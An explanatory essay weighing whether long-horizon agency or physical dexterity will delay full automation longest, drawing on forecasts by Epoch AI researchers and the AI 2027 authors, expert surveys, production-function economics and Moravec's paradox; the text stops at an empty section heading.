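# Long-horizon agency or physical dexterity: which skill will hold back full automation longest

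## The two skills and the forecasters who disagree about them

Full automation is the point at which machines can do every paid task as well and as cheaply as people can. Many AI researchers expect it eventually, but they disagree about what will delay it longest. Some point to digital work, where AI systems can lose track of a long job or choose badly when nobody has defined success. Others point to manual work, because robots still struggle to handle objects that almost any adult can manage.

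A car mechanic's job requires both skills. Suppose a customer complains that the engine loses power on hills. The mechanic does part of the work on a screen, reading fault codes from the car's computer, looking up the manufacturer's service notes, ordering a part and writing the bill. Another part is planning. The mechanic decides which cause to test first, fits a new sensor, finds on a test drive that the fault remains, and starts again from a different guess. Somebody also has to decide whether a fifteen-year-old car is worth repairing. The rest is manual work, such as reaching behind the engine for a clip that nobody can see or loosening a rusted bolt without snapping it.

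The planning calls for long-horizon agency, the ability to pursue a goal without help through many dependent steps, noticing errors and changing the plan. The decision about the old car takes judgment, the ability to choose well when success is ill-defined or feedback comes slowly. The clip and the bolt take dexterity, the ability to handle varied objects, including unfamiliar ones, with hands or grippers. These abilities overlap in practice because a mechanic often learns what is wrong by touch. A machine that could plan but had no sense of touch would still need a person to examine the car by hand.

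Most forecasts that give a date are for remote work automation, a narrower milestone than full automation. It is the point at which AI can do every job that a person can do through a computer. That includes an accountant's job but not a mechanic's, so remote work automation could arrive while dexterity remains unsolved.

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which are neural networks, or programs with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers tune those numbers on many examples, called training data, until the program predicts text well. In reinforcement learning, the program attempts a task many times, and developers score each attempt and adjust the numbers to make high-scoring behavior more common. An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it act, for example by opening files, running programs or clicking through a website. It uses the result of each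 step to choose the next until the job is finished. The counterpart in a robot is its policy, the program that takes in camera images and joint positions many times a second and outputs the next movement.

### Dexterity last, with agency missing too

Ege Erdil, a forecaster formerly at the research group Epoch AI, has stressed each skill at different times. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (December 2024), Erdil ranked kinds of work by how soon machines would take them over. The abstract parts of mathematics and science, including AI research, came early, as did software engineering and the arts that need no physical skill, such as writing novels. So did large parts of senior management, although Erdil expected AI to make managers more productive without replacing them, for social and legal reasons and because good training data is scarce. Car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons would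 be automated later because their jobs take more dexterity.

Erdil's ranking treats those jobs as hard to automate because they need complex perception or handling. Erdil did not count teachers and pharmacists among the hard cases, even though they mostly work in person, because their work needs little of either. The ranking rests on an argument from evolution that Erdil called speculative, and it gives no dates.

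In April 2025, Erdil's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025) gave a median estimate of about 20 years until full automation of remote work, with around a 30% chance that it would happen within ten. The forecast covers only the digital half of the economy. Labor receives about 60% of US output, and jobs that people can do from home pay 46% of US wages, or roughly $7.4 trillion a year. Scaling that to the world, with a markdown for countries that have fewer such jobs, gives about $20 trillion. Erdil treated this sum as the revenue that would correspond to AI doing all remote work, and estimated when the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, would reach it. That would take seven or eight years if Nvidia kept growing at its recent percentage rate, but centuries if its revenue grew in a straight line. Erdil settled on a path between the two, which takes decades because the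 growth rate falls by around 30% each time revenue doubles.

A second estimate supported the same conclusion. If chip prices kept falling at the same rate, in 20 years $10 trillion of annual spending would buy about ten times the raw processing power of all human brains. Erdil therefore took 20 years as a sensible default for when AI work would overtake human work in economic importance.

Neither estimate measures agency, though agency affects them through cost. By Erdil's figures, computers may be billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about 1,000 times faster at translation, but less than ten times faster at agentic tasks such as compiling a research report from the web. Erdil expected computers' speed advantage to keep shrinking as AI took on more agentic work. Even so, the 20-year estimate is mostly a forecast of how long a young industry can keep up its growth. Better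 agents would change it only to the extent that they raised revenue or cut the cost of the work.

Agency was central to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 interview with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI. Erdil estimated that a system able to do everything a remote worker does would arrive in 2045. Besiroglu expected it five years or 20% sooner.

Besiroglu counted perhaps three large abilities that AI had gained over the previous ten years: playing complex games, then using language, then reasoning through mathematics and code. That was about one every three years, or one for each thousandfold increase in the computing power used for training. Besiroglu thought remote work might require several more, possibly including coherence over very long tasks, agency and autonomy, and a full, humanlike grasp of images and other media. Yet only three or four further tenfold increases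 in computing power looked feasible before data centers and chip factories took a sizable share of world output. At the earlier rate, those increases would yield roughly one more large ability, leaving others on the list still missing.

Patel objected that reasoning had also looked like a separate and difficult ability, yet developers had added it to an existing model with perhaps 1% more computing, and agency might need just as little. Besiroglu granted that agency might look simple in hindsight, but replied that the last 1% had been enough only because of the years of work before it. Building a reasoning model in 2015, he said, would have been close to impossible. The disagreement seems hard to settle because nobody can measure "one large ability" as a unit.

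Erdil argued in the interview that people confuse automating a task with automating a job, as when they conclude that a program that books flights has automated the travel agent. Erdil expected AI to manage a flight booking by the end of 2025 but thought this would change little, because booking takes up a small fraction of the agent's working day and the hard part is combining many such tasks. The mechanic's planning is similar. Anyone can look up how to test a sensor, but the customer is paying for someone to notice that the sensor was the wrong guess.

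In a recorded debate from 2025, Matthew Barnett, who also worked at Epoch AI, largely agreed with Erdil about what machines lacked but expected faster progress. Barnett described watching Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, get stuck in loops on a page, even though a chatbot could probably have explained how to get to the next one. He also thought that general handling of objects, such as assembling flat-pack furniture requires, would be hard for machines because evolution had probably honed that skill. His median for the capabilities needed for very rapid economic growth was 10 to 15 years, or perhaps less. Erdil's median for an AI that could do any job a person could in principle do remotely was 30 years.

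Those forecasts are for slightly different milestones, so the gap between them is less firm than it looks. It is easier to compare when each expected economic growth to pass 5% a year and stay there for a couple of years. Erdil said about 35 years, and Barnett said 10 to 15. Erdil expected a longer wait because progress over the previous five years had been uneven. In programming contests, models had gone from worse than nearly any human programmer to among the best in the world, but their agency had improved far more slowly.

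Erdil's estimates of how long it will take to automate all remote work have also varied. His statements within a single year range from about 20 years to 30, and in late 2023 his figure was 40. This suggests that no single one of these dates deserves much weight. Fortune reported that all three forecasters, Besiroglu, Erdil and Barnett, then joined Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate work. Patel disclosed a personal investment in it. Their forecasts date from 2025, before the agents of 2026, and are not a guide to what any of them would say now.

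### AI research first, robots afterward

The *AI 2027* team has revised its forecasts several times this year. In its April 2025 scenario, AI companies automate their own research first. Large numbers of robots follow once the resulting AI systems can design them and direct the factories. Agency therefore arrives before dexterity, but the gap is short because automated research would then be applied to dexterity.

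The milestones these authors track all concern work at a screen. An automated coder is a system so useful that a leading AI company would sooner lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The next milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, which the company would reach when it would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers in the world without AI. The one after that is an AI better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. They describe it as able to automate all white-collar work, which makes it close to remote work automation.

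In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), co-author Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the real pace of progress at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues made a larger change on November 10, 2026, forecasting in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive during 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

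An estimate from METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, influenced Lifland and colleagues most. METR judged that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model forecast had put the chance of a speedup that large at under 4% for November.

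A miss that large is reason to distrust the model in both directions. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they published quickly and may have made modeling errors, and they reached no firm conclusion about where the earlier version had gone wrong. METR's own range was wide, from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. The dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows development. Even with these caveats, Lifland and colleagues expect nearly the same milestone much earlier than Erdil does. Erdil said 2045, while they put the odds of reaching it before 2028 at about even, and neither forecast covers the mechanic's work.

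Other people changed their minds in the same weeks. Patel now expects superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, by 2030, according to Mowshowitz's roundup of reactions to the METR estimate, *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). The roundup also includes a section on the many skeptics.

### Doubts about predicting either skill

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks it is a mistake to rank the two skills by difficulty. He and Sayash Kapoor write the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, and have argued that AI will change the economy over decades, at the speed of earlier general-purpose technologies. In "Fact checking Moravec's paradox," published there in January 2026, Narayanan challenged the observation that some tasks that are hard for people are easy for machines, and the reverse. Researchers repeat this observation constantly, but nobody has tested it, and in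 Narayanan's view it cannot predict what AI will learn next.

The essay applies this to both skills. People who believe that reasoning is easy for machines expect superhuman AI scientists and executives soon, but Narayanan wrote that reasoning in open-ended fields such as law remained very much unsolved. Believing that robotics is hard leads people to assume that manual jobs are safe for years, which Narayanan called false comfort. Computer vision was the standard example of something machines could not do until its performance improved sharply around 2012. Robot hands could also improve suddenly, and nobody would predict it.

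The essay recommends watching adoption instead. Electric power took about 40 years to replace steam in factories, and Waymo began testing self-driving cars on public roads more than 15 years ago. If new abilities spread that slowly, societies have time to react after a breakthrough and don't need to guess which one comes next.

This answers a different question from the one Erdil and *AI 2027* address, which is when machines could do the work. Slow adoption determines when they actually do it. The Waymo example mixes the two questions, since a good part of those years went into making the cars drive well enough, which is a matter of capability. But the warning about prediction holds whether or not adoption is slow, and it applies to anyone confident that programming will be automated before plumbing.

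In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote at a machine-learning conference, Narayanan added a condition, calling the "normal technology" framework correct and useful unless and until there is a discontinuity. The talk also gave Narayanan's reasons for not worrying about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Lifland and colleagues now expect that process to take off in 2027, so it may become clear fairly soon which camp is right.

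### What larger groups of researchers expect

Individual forecasters are self-selected and the loudest are not typical, which surveys partly correct for. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has polled researchers who publish at the top AI conferences, and 2,778 of them answered in 2023. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents a newer round, from 2024. Its full title ends with "sooner than we thought", so the 2023 dates are probably on the late side by now. A separate panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting contests) answered a related question between April 20 and May 11, 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results.

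| Who answered | What machines must be able to do | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers, 2023 (AI Impacts) | Every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
| Researchers, 2023 (AI Impacts) | Any occupation, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2116 |
| Experts, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | Nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
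| Superforecasters, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | The same | 2047, if it comes before 2100 |

The first two rows look contradictory because the researchers' forecasts are 69 years apart. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to fill every occupation immediately or very soon after. The researchers also gave a 10% chance of machines that could do every task by 2027, but did not reach 10% for every occupation until 2037.

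The survey's definition doesn't support one explanation for the later date, that it includes the time businesses need to adopt the machines. Both questions are about what is feasible. AI Impacts defines full automation of labor as the point when, for any occupation, machines "could be built" to do it better and more cheaply than people. By contrast, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, describes full automation of labor as needing economic deployment as well as capability.

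The gap more likely comes from how the questions were asked. Different respondents answered each one, and those who dated the automation of all occupations had first given dates for particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. Someone who has just thought about a surgeon's day probably has more of the work in mind than someone considering "every task" in the abstract, which is the point Erdil makes about the travel agent. If that is right, the 69-year gap reflects how concretely respondents were thinking, and neither median should be taken alone as what researchers believe. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* suggests instead quoting a range that covers both questions, with a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations becomes feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

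The 2026 panel left out physical work. Its threshold was a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median expert date for this digital half alone was 2050, with a 25% chance of it coming before 2039 and a 25% chance after 2065. However, the experts answered six months before METR's estimate of the speedup.

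Comparing the panel's 2050 for non-physical work with the researchers' 2047 for every task cannot show how many years dexterity adds. Different people answered the two surveys, three years apart, and the panel's date leaves out the one-in-five chance that the milestone does not arrive this century.

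## What makes a skill the binding constraint

The binding constraint is the missing capability whose improvement would extend automation most if nothing else changed. Knowing exactly when machines will match humans at each skill would not settle which one holds automation back more. People who call a skill binding may mean that machines will match it last, that its absence reduces output most today, or that its absence caps growth. These descriptions can apply to different skills, even within one workplace.

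In a hospital, sewing blood vessels together under a microscope might be the last task that machines learn to do, but only a few surgeons do it. Keeping records, booking beds and billing insurers might take up more of the payroll than any other work. If so, software that did all of it would save the most money now. But even if the paperwork cost nothing, the hospital could treat only as many patients as its nurses could wash, turn and feed.

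Forecasters make all three kinds of claim. Erdil ranks jobs by the order in which machines will match people, with mechanics and surgeons late. Erdil also put the size of remote work at $20 trillion a year. Erdil expects no large acceleration in growth until AI has automated much of the economy, because AI research needs computing power and data as well as thought.

Economists can use Hulten's theorem to estimate what a missing capability costs today. Under the theorem, a small percentage fall in a task's cost raises the economy's productivity by that percentage times the task's share of total spending. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, applies the theorem to the year 2030. In the middle of its three scenarios, AI can help with 30% of the work people do, firms use it for 40% of that, and it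 cuts the cost of the work it is used for by about 36% (0.45 in logarithms). Labor accounts for 60% of spending, so productivity rises by 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%. The theorem works only for modest changes, because a large fall in a task's cost also changes its share of spending.

### Digital and physical work in one formula

For large changes, economists use a production function, a formula that turns amounts of different inputs into total output. With two kinds of work it can take this form:

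Y = (aC^r + (1 − a)P^r)^(1/r), where r = (s − 1)/s

Y is output, C is the amount of digital work, P is the amount of physical work, and a is digital work's share of spending today. C and P both equal 1 today, so Y does too. The elasticity of substitution, s, measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other. The two kinds are complements when s is below 1, meaning that a surplus of one is of little use without the other, and substitutes when s is above 1. When s is 1, the formula becomes Y = C^a × P^(1 − a).

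Suppose a is 0.46 and s is 0.5. Then r is −1 and the formula simplifies to Y = 1/(0.46/C + 0.54/P). If digital work becomes unlimited while physical work stays the same, the first term falls to zero and output rises to 1/0.54, or 1.85 times today's level. If physical work becomes unlimited instead, output rises to 1/0.46, or 2.17 times today's level. Physical work is therefore the tighter limit in this example, but only because its share of spending is slightly larger.

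| Elasticity s | Output with ten times the digital work | Output with unlimited digital work | Output with unlimited physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.39 |
| 0.5 | 1.71 | 1.85 | 2.17 |
| 1 | 2.9 | no limit | no limit |
| 2 | 4.0 | no limit | no limit |

When s is 0.5, most of the gain in output comes early. A tenfold increase in digital work raises output to 1.71 times its starting level and cuts digital work's share of spending from 46% to about 8%, so making it still cheaper would add little to output. Agriculture's share of US output similarly fell as machines took over farm work, and it is now only 1–2%.

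The 46% wage share that Erdil used to estimate the size of remote work comes from *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020). Dingel and Neiman sorted nearly 1,000 US occupations using surveys of the people in them. They ruled out an occupation if, for example, its workers spend most of their time walking, rarely use email, or consider handling objects very important. The remaining occupations contain 37% of US jobs. Dingel and Neiman call this an upper bound because they excluded only jobs with a clear obstacle to working from home. They counted nearly all teachers as able to work from home, and leaving teachers out would lower the figure by about six percentage points.

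The share of wages paid to certain jobs only roughly approximates the share of tasks, because wages cover whole occupations. An accountant's salary, for example, also pays for visiting a client's warehouse to count stock. For Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work*, Barnett used a language model to classify individual tasks and found that people could do 34% of them remotely. Only 13% of occupations had top five tasks that could all be done remotely. If *a* is 0.34, unlimited digital work would raise output only 1.52-fold, and unlimited physical work would raise it 2.94-fold.

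The two halves of the formula also don't correspond neatly to agency and dexterity. Dingel and Neiman put many jobs in the physical half because the worker deals directly with the public, which may take no special dexterity. The digital half includes plenty of short, routine work that needs little agency. So the example shows how much depends on physical and digital work, but it probably overstates how much depends on dexterity or agency.

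### Weak links

Everything in the table depends on s. *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, by the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), sets s at 0.3 in a model where the economy consists of many tasks, all essential. If machines supplied unlimited amounts of every task but one, output would equal the amount of the remaining task. The paper calls such tasks weak links.

Jones and Tonetti's model is meant to explain the past as well as the future. They estimate that if US businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while existing machines kept improving, 87% of the productivity growth between then and 2023 would not have happened. Improving machines that do the same tasks soon adds little, because the tasks people still do limit output, so most growth came from giving machines more tasks. The estimate relies on a measurement they call "heroic", which came from asking ChatGPT's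 research tool what share of tasks firms had automated each year.

Jones and Tonetti find that if automation follows its historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, incomes in their model become infinite around 2060, but only after machines take over the last weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) likewise argues that growth cannot accelerate much until the vast majority of weak links are gone.

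The weak link can also be cognitive. Jones points out that computers can invert matrices extremely quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. If machines lack judgment, limits on digital work keep C from becoming unlimited. The 1.85-fold limit assumes that machines already have agency and judgment.

Korinek and colleagues find that research is limited too, because it still needs physical tasks. Partly for this reason, AI's contribution to new ideas raises labor productivity by well under 1% by 2030, even in their most extreme scenario. Their model leaves out rapid progress in robotics and some of the ways research could speed up automation. If robots followed automated research as quickly as they do in *AI 2027*, P would rise, and so would the ceiling.

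Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) objects that Jones's forecasts are too slow. Jones's fastest scenario has growth reaching 13% a year by 2040, while the blogger expects at least 30% because automation will come sooner. They disagree partly about dates, which the weak-link model doesn't supply independently. The model also can't serve as evidence that dexterity will come last, because Jones and Tonetti cite Moravec's paradox to justify an assumption they use to estimate how automation has worked, that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labor costs first.

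### How easily digital work replaces physical work

Jones and Tonetti base their low elasticity on studies of how easily machines and other capital replace labor, most of which find values between 0.3 and 0.7. They argue that the elasticity between individual tasks must be lower, because those studies also capture firms moving tasks from people to machines. The history of computing is consistent with a low elasticity. A chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. Korinek and colleagues use an elasticity of 0.5 and note that published estimates range from below 1 to above 1.

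Barnett thinks the true elasticity of substitution between remote and in-person work is far above 1. About a third of US workers switched to remote work in 2020, and output fell by 9.2% between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. Barnett considers this drop small and infers that remote work replaced in-person work easily. Studies of how well skilled workers replace unskilled ones also find high elasticities, mostly between 1 and 3, and perhaps nearer 4 after correcting for publication bias. With an elasticity of 10 and at least 100 times as many remote workers, output in Barnett's model grows more than tenfold.

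Even with s at 0.5, Barnett finds that output could roughly double. With a 34% share for digital work, the formula alone gives a ceiling of about 1.5. Barnett's result is higher because half the office workers AI displaces move into physical work, which raises P. Retraining workers can therefore raise the ceiling considerably without progress in robotics.

The pandemic evidence is weaker than it looks, because most people who went home in 2020 kept doing the same work. That shows how much office work was already digital, but it is little evidence of whether digital work can replace a nurse. Barnett accepts that this reading is possible and replies that a larger digital share would still mean a large gain. That is true up to a point, but with s at 0.5, even a 60% share would cap output at 2.5 times today's level. Comparing skilled with unskilled workers doesn't help much either, since some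 highly skilled workers, such as surgeons, work by hand.

*Comment on Barnett (2025)*, a reply published online, raises the deeper problem that the elasticity can change as digital work expands. It describes an economy with two firms, one of accountants and one of bricklayers. Customers switch easily between their products, so digital work at first looks like an excellent substitute for physical work, and the overall elasticity starts near 10. But neither firm can do without some physical work. As digital work gets cheaper, physical work takes up more of both firms' costs, and the elasticity eventually drops below 1. In one version of the model, output levels off at about 2.3 times its starting level.

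Another version allows a fiftyfold increase, so the model shows only that a ceiling can appear even when current data show no sign of one. None of the estimates on either side directly measures how well digital work replaces physical work. For very large increases in digital work, though, a value below 1 seems more plausible, because small physical steps that are cheap today would dominate costs. In the shorter CEPR version of their study, *How many jobs can be done at home?*, Dingel and Neiman similarly warned that jobs done at home and jobs done elsewhere probably depend on each other.

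University of Pennsylvania researchers Kording and Marinescu find the same two possible outcomes in a model of "physical" and "intelligence" sectors. Adding more AI eventually stops raising output if the sectors are complements, but growth continues if they are perfect substitutes. In Penn Today's *How might AI shape future work, wages, jobs*, Kording leans toward complements because "we kind of need actual stuff."

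### Work that growth can do without

Jones and Tonetti treat every task as essential. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Restrepo instead separates bottleneck work from supplementary work. Work is a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the amount of that work or the value of an extra unit of it. Work is supplementary (called "accessory" in the July 2025 draft) if the economy can keep growing while the amount of that work stays the same and its price stays within bounds.

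Restrepo lists producing energy, maintaining infrastructure, advancing science and making decisions as possible bottlenecks, while arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support and judicial work might be supplementary. Both lists include screen work and manual work. A lack of dexterity could therefore cap growth if robots can't repair power lines, but might matter little if they can't make pottery. Similarly, agency might matter a great deal in running a laboratory and much less in answering customers' complaints.

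In Restrepo's model, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work. If only people did some of it, its supply would stay fixed while everything else expanded, and growth would stall. But people may keep some supplementary work because computing power is more valuable elsewhere. With so many workers available for those tasks, their wages would fall below the cost of replacing them.

The last skill to be automated is not necessarily the one that caps growth. The last human job might survive long after machines can do it because it isn't worth automating. Full automation also depends on cost, so on Restrepo's account it might never arrive, even if no missing skill is holding back growth.

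The model assumes that AI will be able to do all work, including controlling machinery, so it cannot be used to predict whether agency or dexterity will take longer. It does suggest that people who can do a bottleneck task earn a premium while AI cannot, and that the premium disappears once machines can do the last part of their work. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario for 2030, which assumes that AI affects only digital work, wages in office and professional jobs are 11.5% lower than they would be without AI, while wages in other jobs are 34% higher.

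### Jobs that need both skills

Employers mostly hire whole people, whereas a production function treats digital and physical work as things they buy separately by the hour. Suppose a garage's only mechanic spends three hours a day on diagnosis, orders and bills and five hours using tools. Software that took over the three hours would let the mechanic repair more cars, if more customers were waiting, but the garage would still need a mechanic. It would also still need one if it had a robot that could use the tools but not diagnose faults. The garage saves a whole wage only when machines have both skills, so whichever skill they acquire second will seem to have been the binding constraint.

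In a larger business, automating part of each job can reduce the number of workers needed. Suppose ten mechanics each work eight hours a day and spend three of those hours on digital tasks. If software did those tasks, seven people could cover the remaining 50 hours of work. But this works only if the digital tasks can be separated from the physical work, and a mechanic may have to loosen a bolt before knowing which part to order.

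Office work has the same difficulty. An Epoch AI essay on why short tasks remain unautomated gives the example of email. A language model can write a good reply in seconds, but it may not know whether the recipient wants the job on offer, or what two colleagues agreed over lunch. According to the essay, a machine that could do every one-second task could run the entire economy if splitting work added no overhead, but in practice each piece depends on what came before.

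People usually reply that firms can redesign jobs around what machines do well. Jones and Tonetti describe how people tilled the soil by hand, then with an ox and plow, and now with satellite-guided tractors. Neither the plow nor the tractor had to swing a hoe like a person. Similarly, a garage could use software to diagnose faults and hire less experienced people to follow its instructions. Carmakers could also build engines from sealed units that a simple robot can swap, so that nobody has to reach for a hidden clip.

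Some jobs can be redesigned quickly. Dingel and Neiman rated only 5% of jobs for health practitioners and technicians as possible from home, yet during the pandemic many doctors began seeing patients by video. They did so by separating talking to a patient from examining one, and job-level figures could not show that these tasks were separable. Barnett notes that the quality of care may have fallen in ways that official output figures missed.

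Automating part of a job also changes what the rest pays. Korinek and colleagues cite work by Autor and Thompson, who find that automating an occupation's expert tasks lowers the wage for the remaining work, while automating its inexpert tasks raises it. If software took over diagnosis, a garage might pay its remaining staff less, and a robot would have to be cheaper to replace them. If physical labor became scarce across the economy, their pay could rise instead, giving firms more reason to buy the robot.

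## Moravec's paradox and the argument from evolution

People who expect manual work to be automated last usually point to the order in which machines have acquired skills so far. The roboticist Hans Moravec described that order in *Mind Children* (1988), in the original form of what is now called Moravec's paradox. He wrote that computers could already match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility.

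The contrast surprised people who built robots. As Moravec recalled in *The Universal Robot* (1991), early AI programs solved reasoning problems about as well as college freshmen. Then, in the early 1970s, research groups at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their computers. The best of these robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely. By 1991 Carnegie Mellon University had desk-sized computers that ranked among the world's top 100 chess players, though a person had to type in the moves. A robot that could find and move the pieces was still complicated and unreliable.

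Moravec explained the paradox through evolution. Human ancestors depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain became very good at both. People take these abilities for granted because everyone has them. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are bad at it in absolute terms, but they had no competition until computers arrived. Moravec estimated that an average computer in 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal at chess, and a million times less capable at perception and movement. He also counted common sense among computers' weaknesses; a medical program of the time, for example, might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle.

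Moravec seems to have underestimated the difficulty his own paradox describes. He expected that between 2000 and 2010 there would be general-purpose robots that could clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients, using computers that performed a billion operations a second. A single AI chip now performs about a million times as many. Yet no existing system can crack an egg, separate it and make an omelet in an unfamiliar kitchen, according to *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), a review of what AI could take from neuroscience.

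### Whether the pattern exists

Narayanan doubts the observation itself. To test it, researchers would have to score a sample of tasks by how hard people and machines find them, and the result would depend on which tasks they chose. Tic-tac-toe is easy for both, while predicting hit songs and reading undeciphered scripts are hard for both. Researchers seldom discuss such tasks, because programmers solve the easy ones without comment and nobody makes progress on the hard ones. They do discuss playing soccer, which is easy for people and hard for machines, and searching the web, which is the reverse. Anyone who looks only at examples like those will conclude that the tasks people find easy are hard for machines, and vice versa.

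The objection has less force against a forecast about jobs, because the sample is then the work that employers pay for. Software already does much of the paid work that is easy for both people and machines. A machine can replace a worker without reading a script that no person can read. Some paid work, such as picking stocks, is hard for everyone, but the machine only has to match the fund manager. Narayanan's main complaint still applies, since nobody seems to have drawn the graph for jobs either.

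*CogToM* (2026) provides a small test of Moravec's paradox, using questions about what other people know, want or perceive. It compares the accuracy of language models with how often two human experts agree on an answer. On most tasks the two figures are close, so what is hard for people is also hard for the models. The exceptions are tasks on which the experts agree more than 90% of the time but the models average only 30–80%, with the lowest scores on questions about perception. This is some evidence that the paradox describes exceptions rather than a general rule. However, agreement between two experts is only a rough measure of difficulty, and answering questions is very different from handling objects.

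Erdil's version is more limited than the popular one. He thinks brains and artificial neural networks work on similar principles, so a task that is hard for one should tend to be hard for the other. He thinks this pattern is hard to see because natural selection has improved some human skills far more than others.

### What the genome could have encoded

Erdil begins with the size of the genome to explain how evolution could make a skill hard to copy. The brain has around 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Recording the strength of each one in one byte would take 100 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which Erdil puts at 400 megabytes, though at two bits per pair it would be 750 megabytes. With either figure, the genome is more than 100,000 times too small to list the strength of every connection.

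So evolution cannot have trained the brain the way developers train a language model, by adjusting each connection. The genome can specify the brain's general layout, the rules by which experience changes the connections, and some basic instincts. Each person has to learn the rest. Erdil therefore describes evolution as a search for better ways to design and train a neural network.

Erdil then estimates how much computation that training takes. If each synapse fires between one and 100 times a second, the brain performs 10^14 to 10^16 operations a second, roughly what one Nvidia H100 chip can do. A person has lived about a billion seconds by age 30, so growing up takes 10^23 to 10^25 operations. By late 2024 the leading AI models had been trained with at least this much computation, and on far more data than any person sees. Epoch AI attributes differences in performance to computing power,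 data and algorithms. Erdil reasons that if machines are not short of computing power or data, people's remaining advantages must come from better algorithms.

Those advantages are uneven. A language model can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and answer hard questions about them, which no person can do. Erdil's argument needs a way to tell where the brain's algorithms are especially good.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a reason to doubt that people are good only at skills that evolved long ago. He told Patel in November 2025 that evolution had probably helped people a great deal with vision, hearing and movement. But people also learn mathematics and programming reliably from few examples, and their distant ancestors needed neither. Sutskever took this as a sign that people may be better learners than models. Models already outperformed the average person at both subjects,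 but he did not think they were better at learning them.

Erdil could accept most of this, since learning quickly from experience is itself an old and valuable ability. But then the evolutionary age of a job's skills is less useful for predicting how hard the job is to automate. A new mechanic has to learn the garage's habits and the common faults of the cars it services, and an accountant has similar things to learn in a new office. If machines lack a general ability to learn on the job, that limits them in both kinds of work.

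### Which skills evolution improved most

Erdil expects the brain to have its best algorithms for skills that are both old and important for survival. Age matters because natural selection is slow. Even when bacteria in a laboratory need antibiotic resistance to survive, the trait can take hundreds of generations to become dominant. Perception and movement meet both conditions, but the reasoning that separates people from chimpanzees is too new.

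This argument assumes there was room for improvement. If evolution had found the best possible design early, the extra time would have added nothing. Erdil takes AI's poor performance on some tasks as a sign that much better designs require long optimization, though he does not call it decisive. The inference is also slightly circular, because that poor performance is what the argument is supposed to explain.

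Communication fits the argument poorly, because animals have signaled to each other for a very long time, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil raised this problem himself and answered that being good at communication brings little advantage in a species whose other members are bad at it, so selection was weak until human culture began to develop quickly. That is plausible, but nobody has an independent measure of how strongly selection acted on a skill, so a defender of the argument can always explain an exception afterward by saying that the pressure was low.

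Narayanan questions whether reasoning is a separate skill. Moravec had in mind programs such as STRIPS, from the 1970s, which worked out how to stack blocks by applying fixed rules. Such programs worked where people could write down all the rules and failed almost everywhere else. Reasoning about open-ended problems takes common sense, which is one of the skills that are supposed to be hard for machines. Narayanan speculates that human reasoning depends on abilities that evolved in animals over hundreds of millions of years. If so, a lawyer's work might be hard to automate for the same reason as a plumber's.

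Language models are evidence that machines can acquire at least part of this foundation without a body. In his debate with Barnett, Erdil noted that models were getting steadily better at answering questions about what happens when somebody puts one object on top of another. They learned this mostly from text. But he added that this improvement had not transformed the economy, so the ability could not have been the main thing machines were missing.

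### How much people differ

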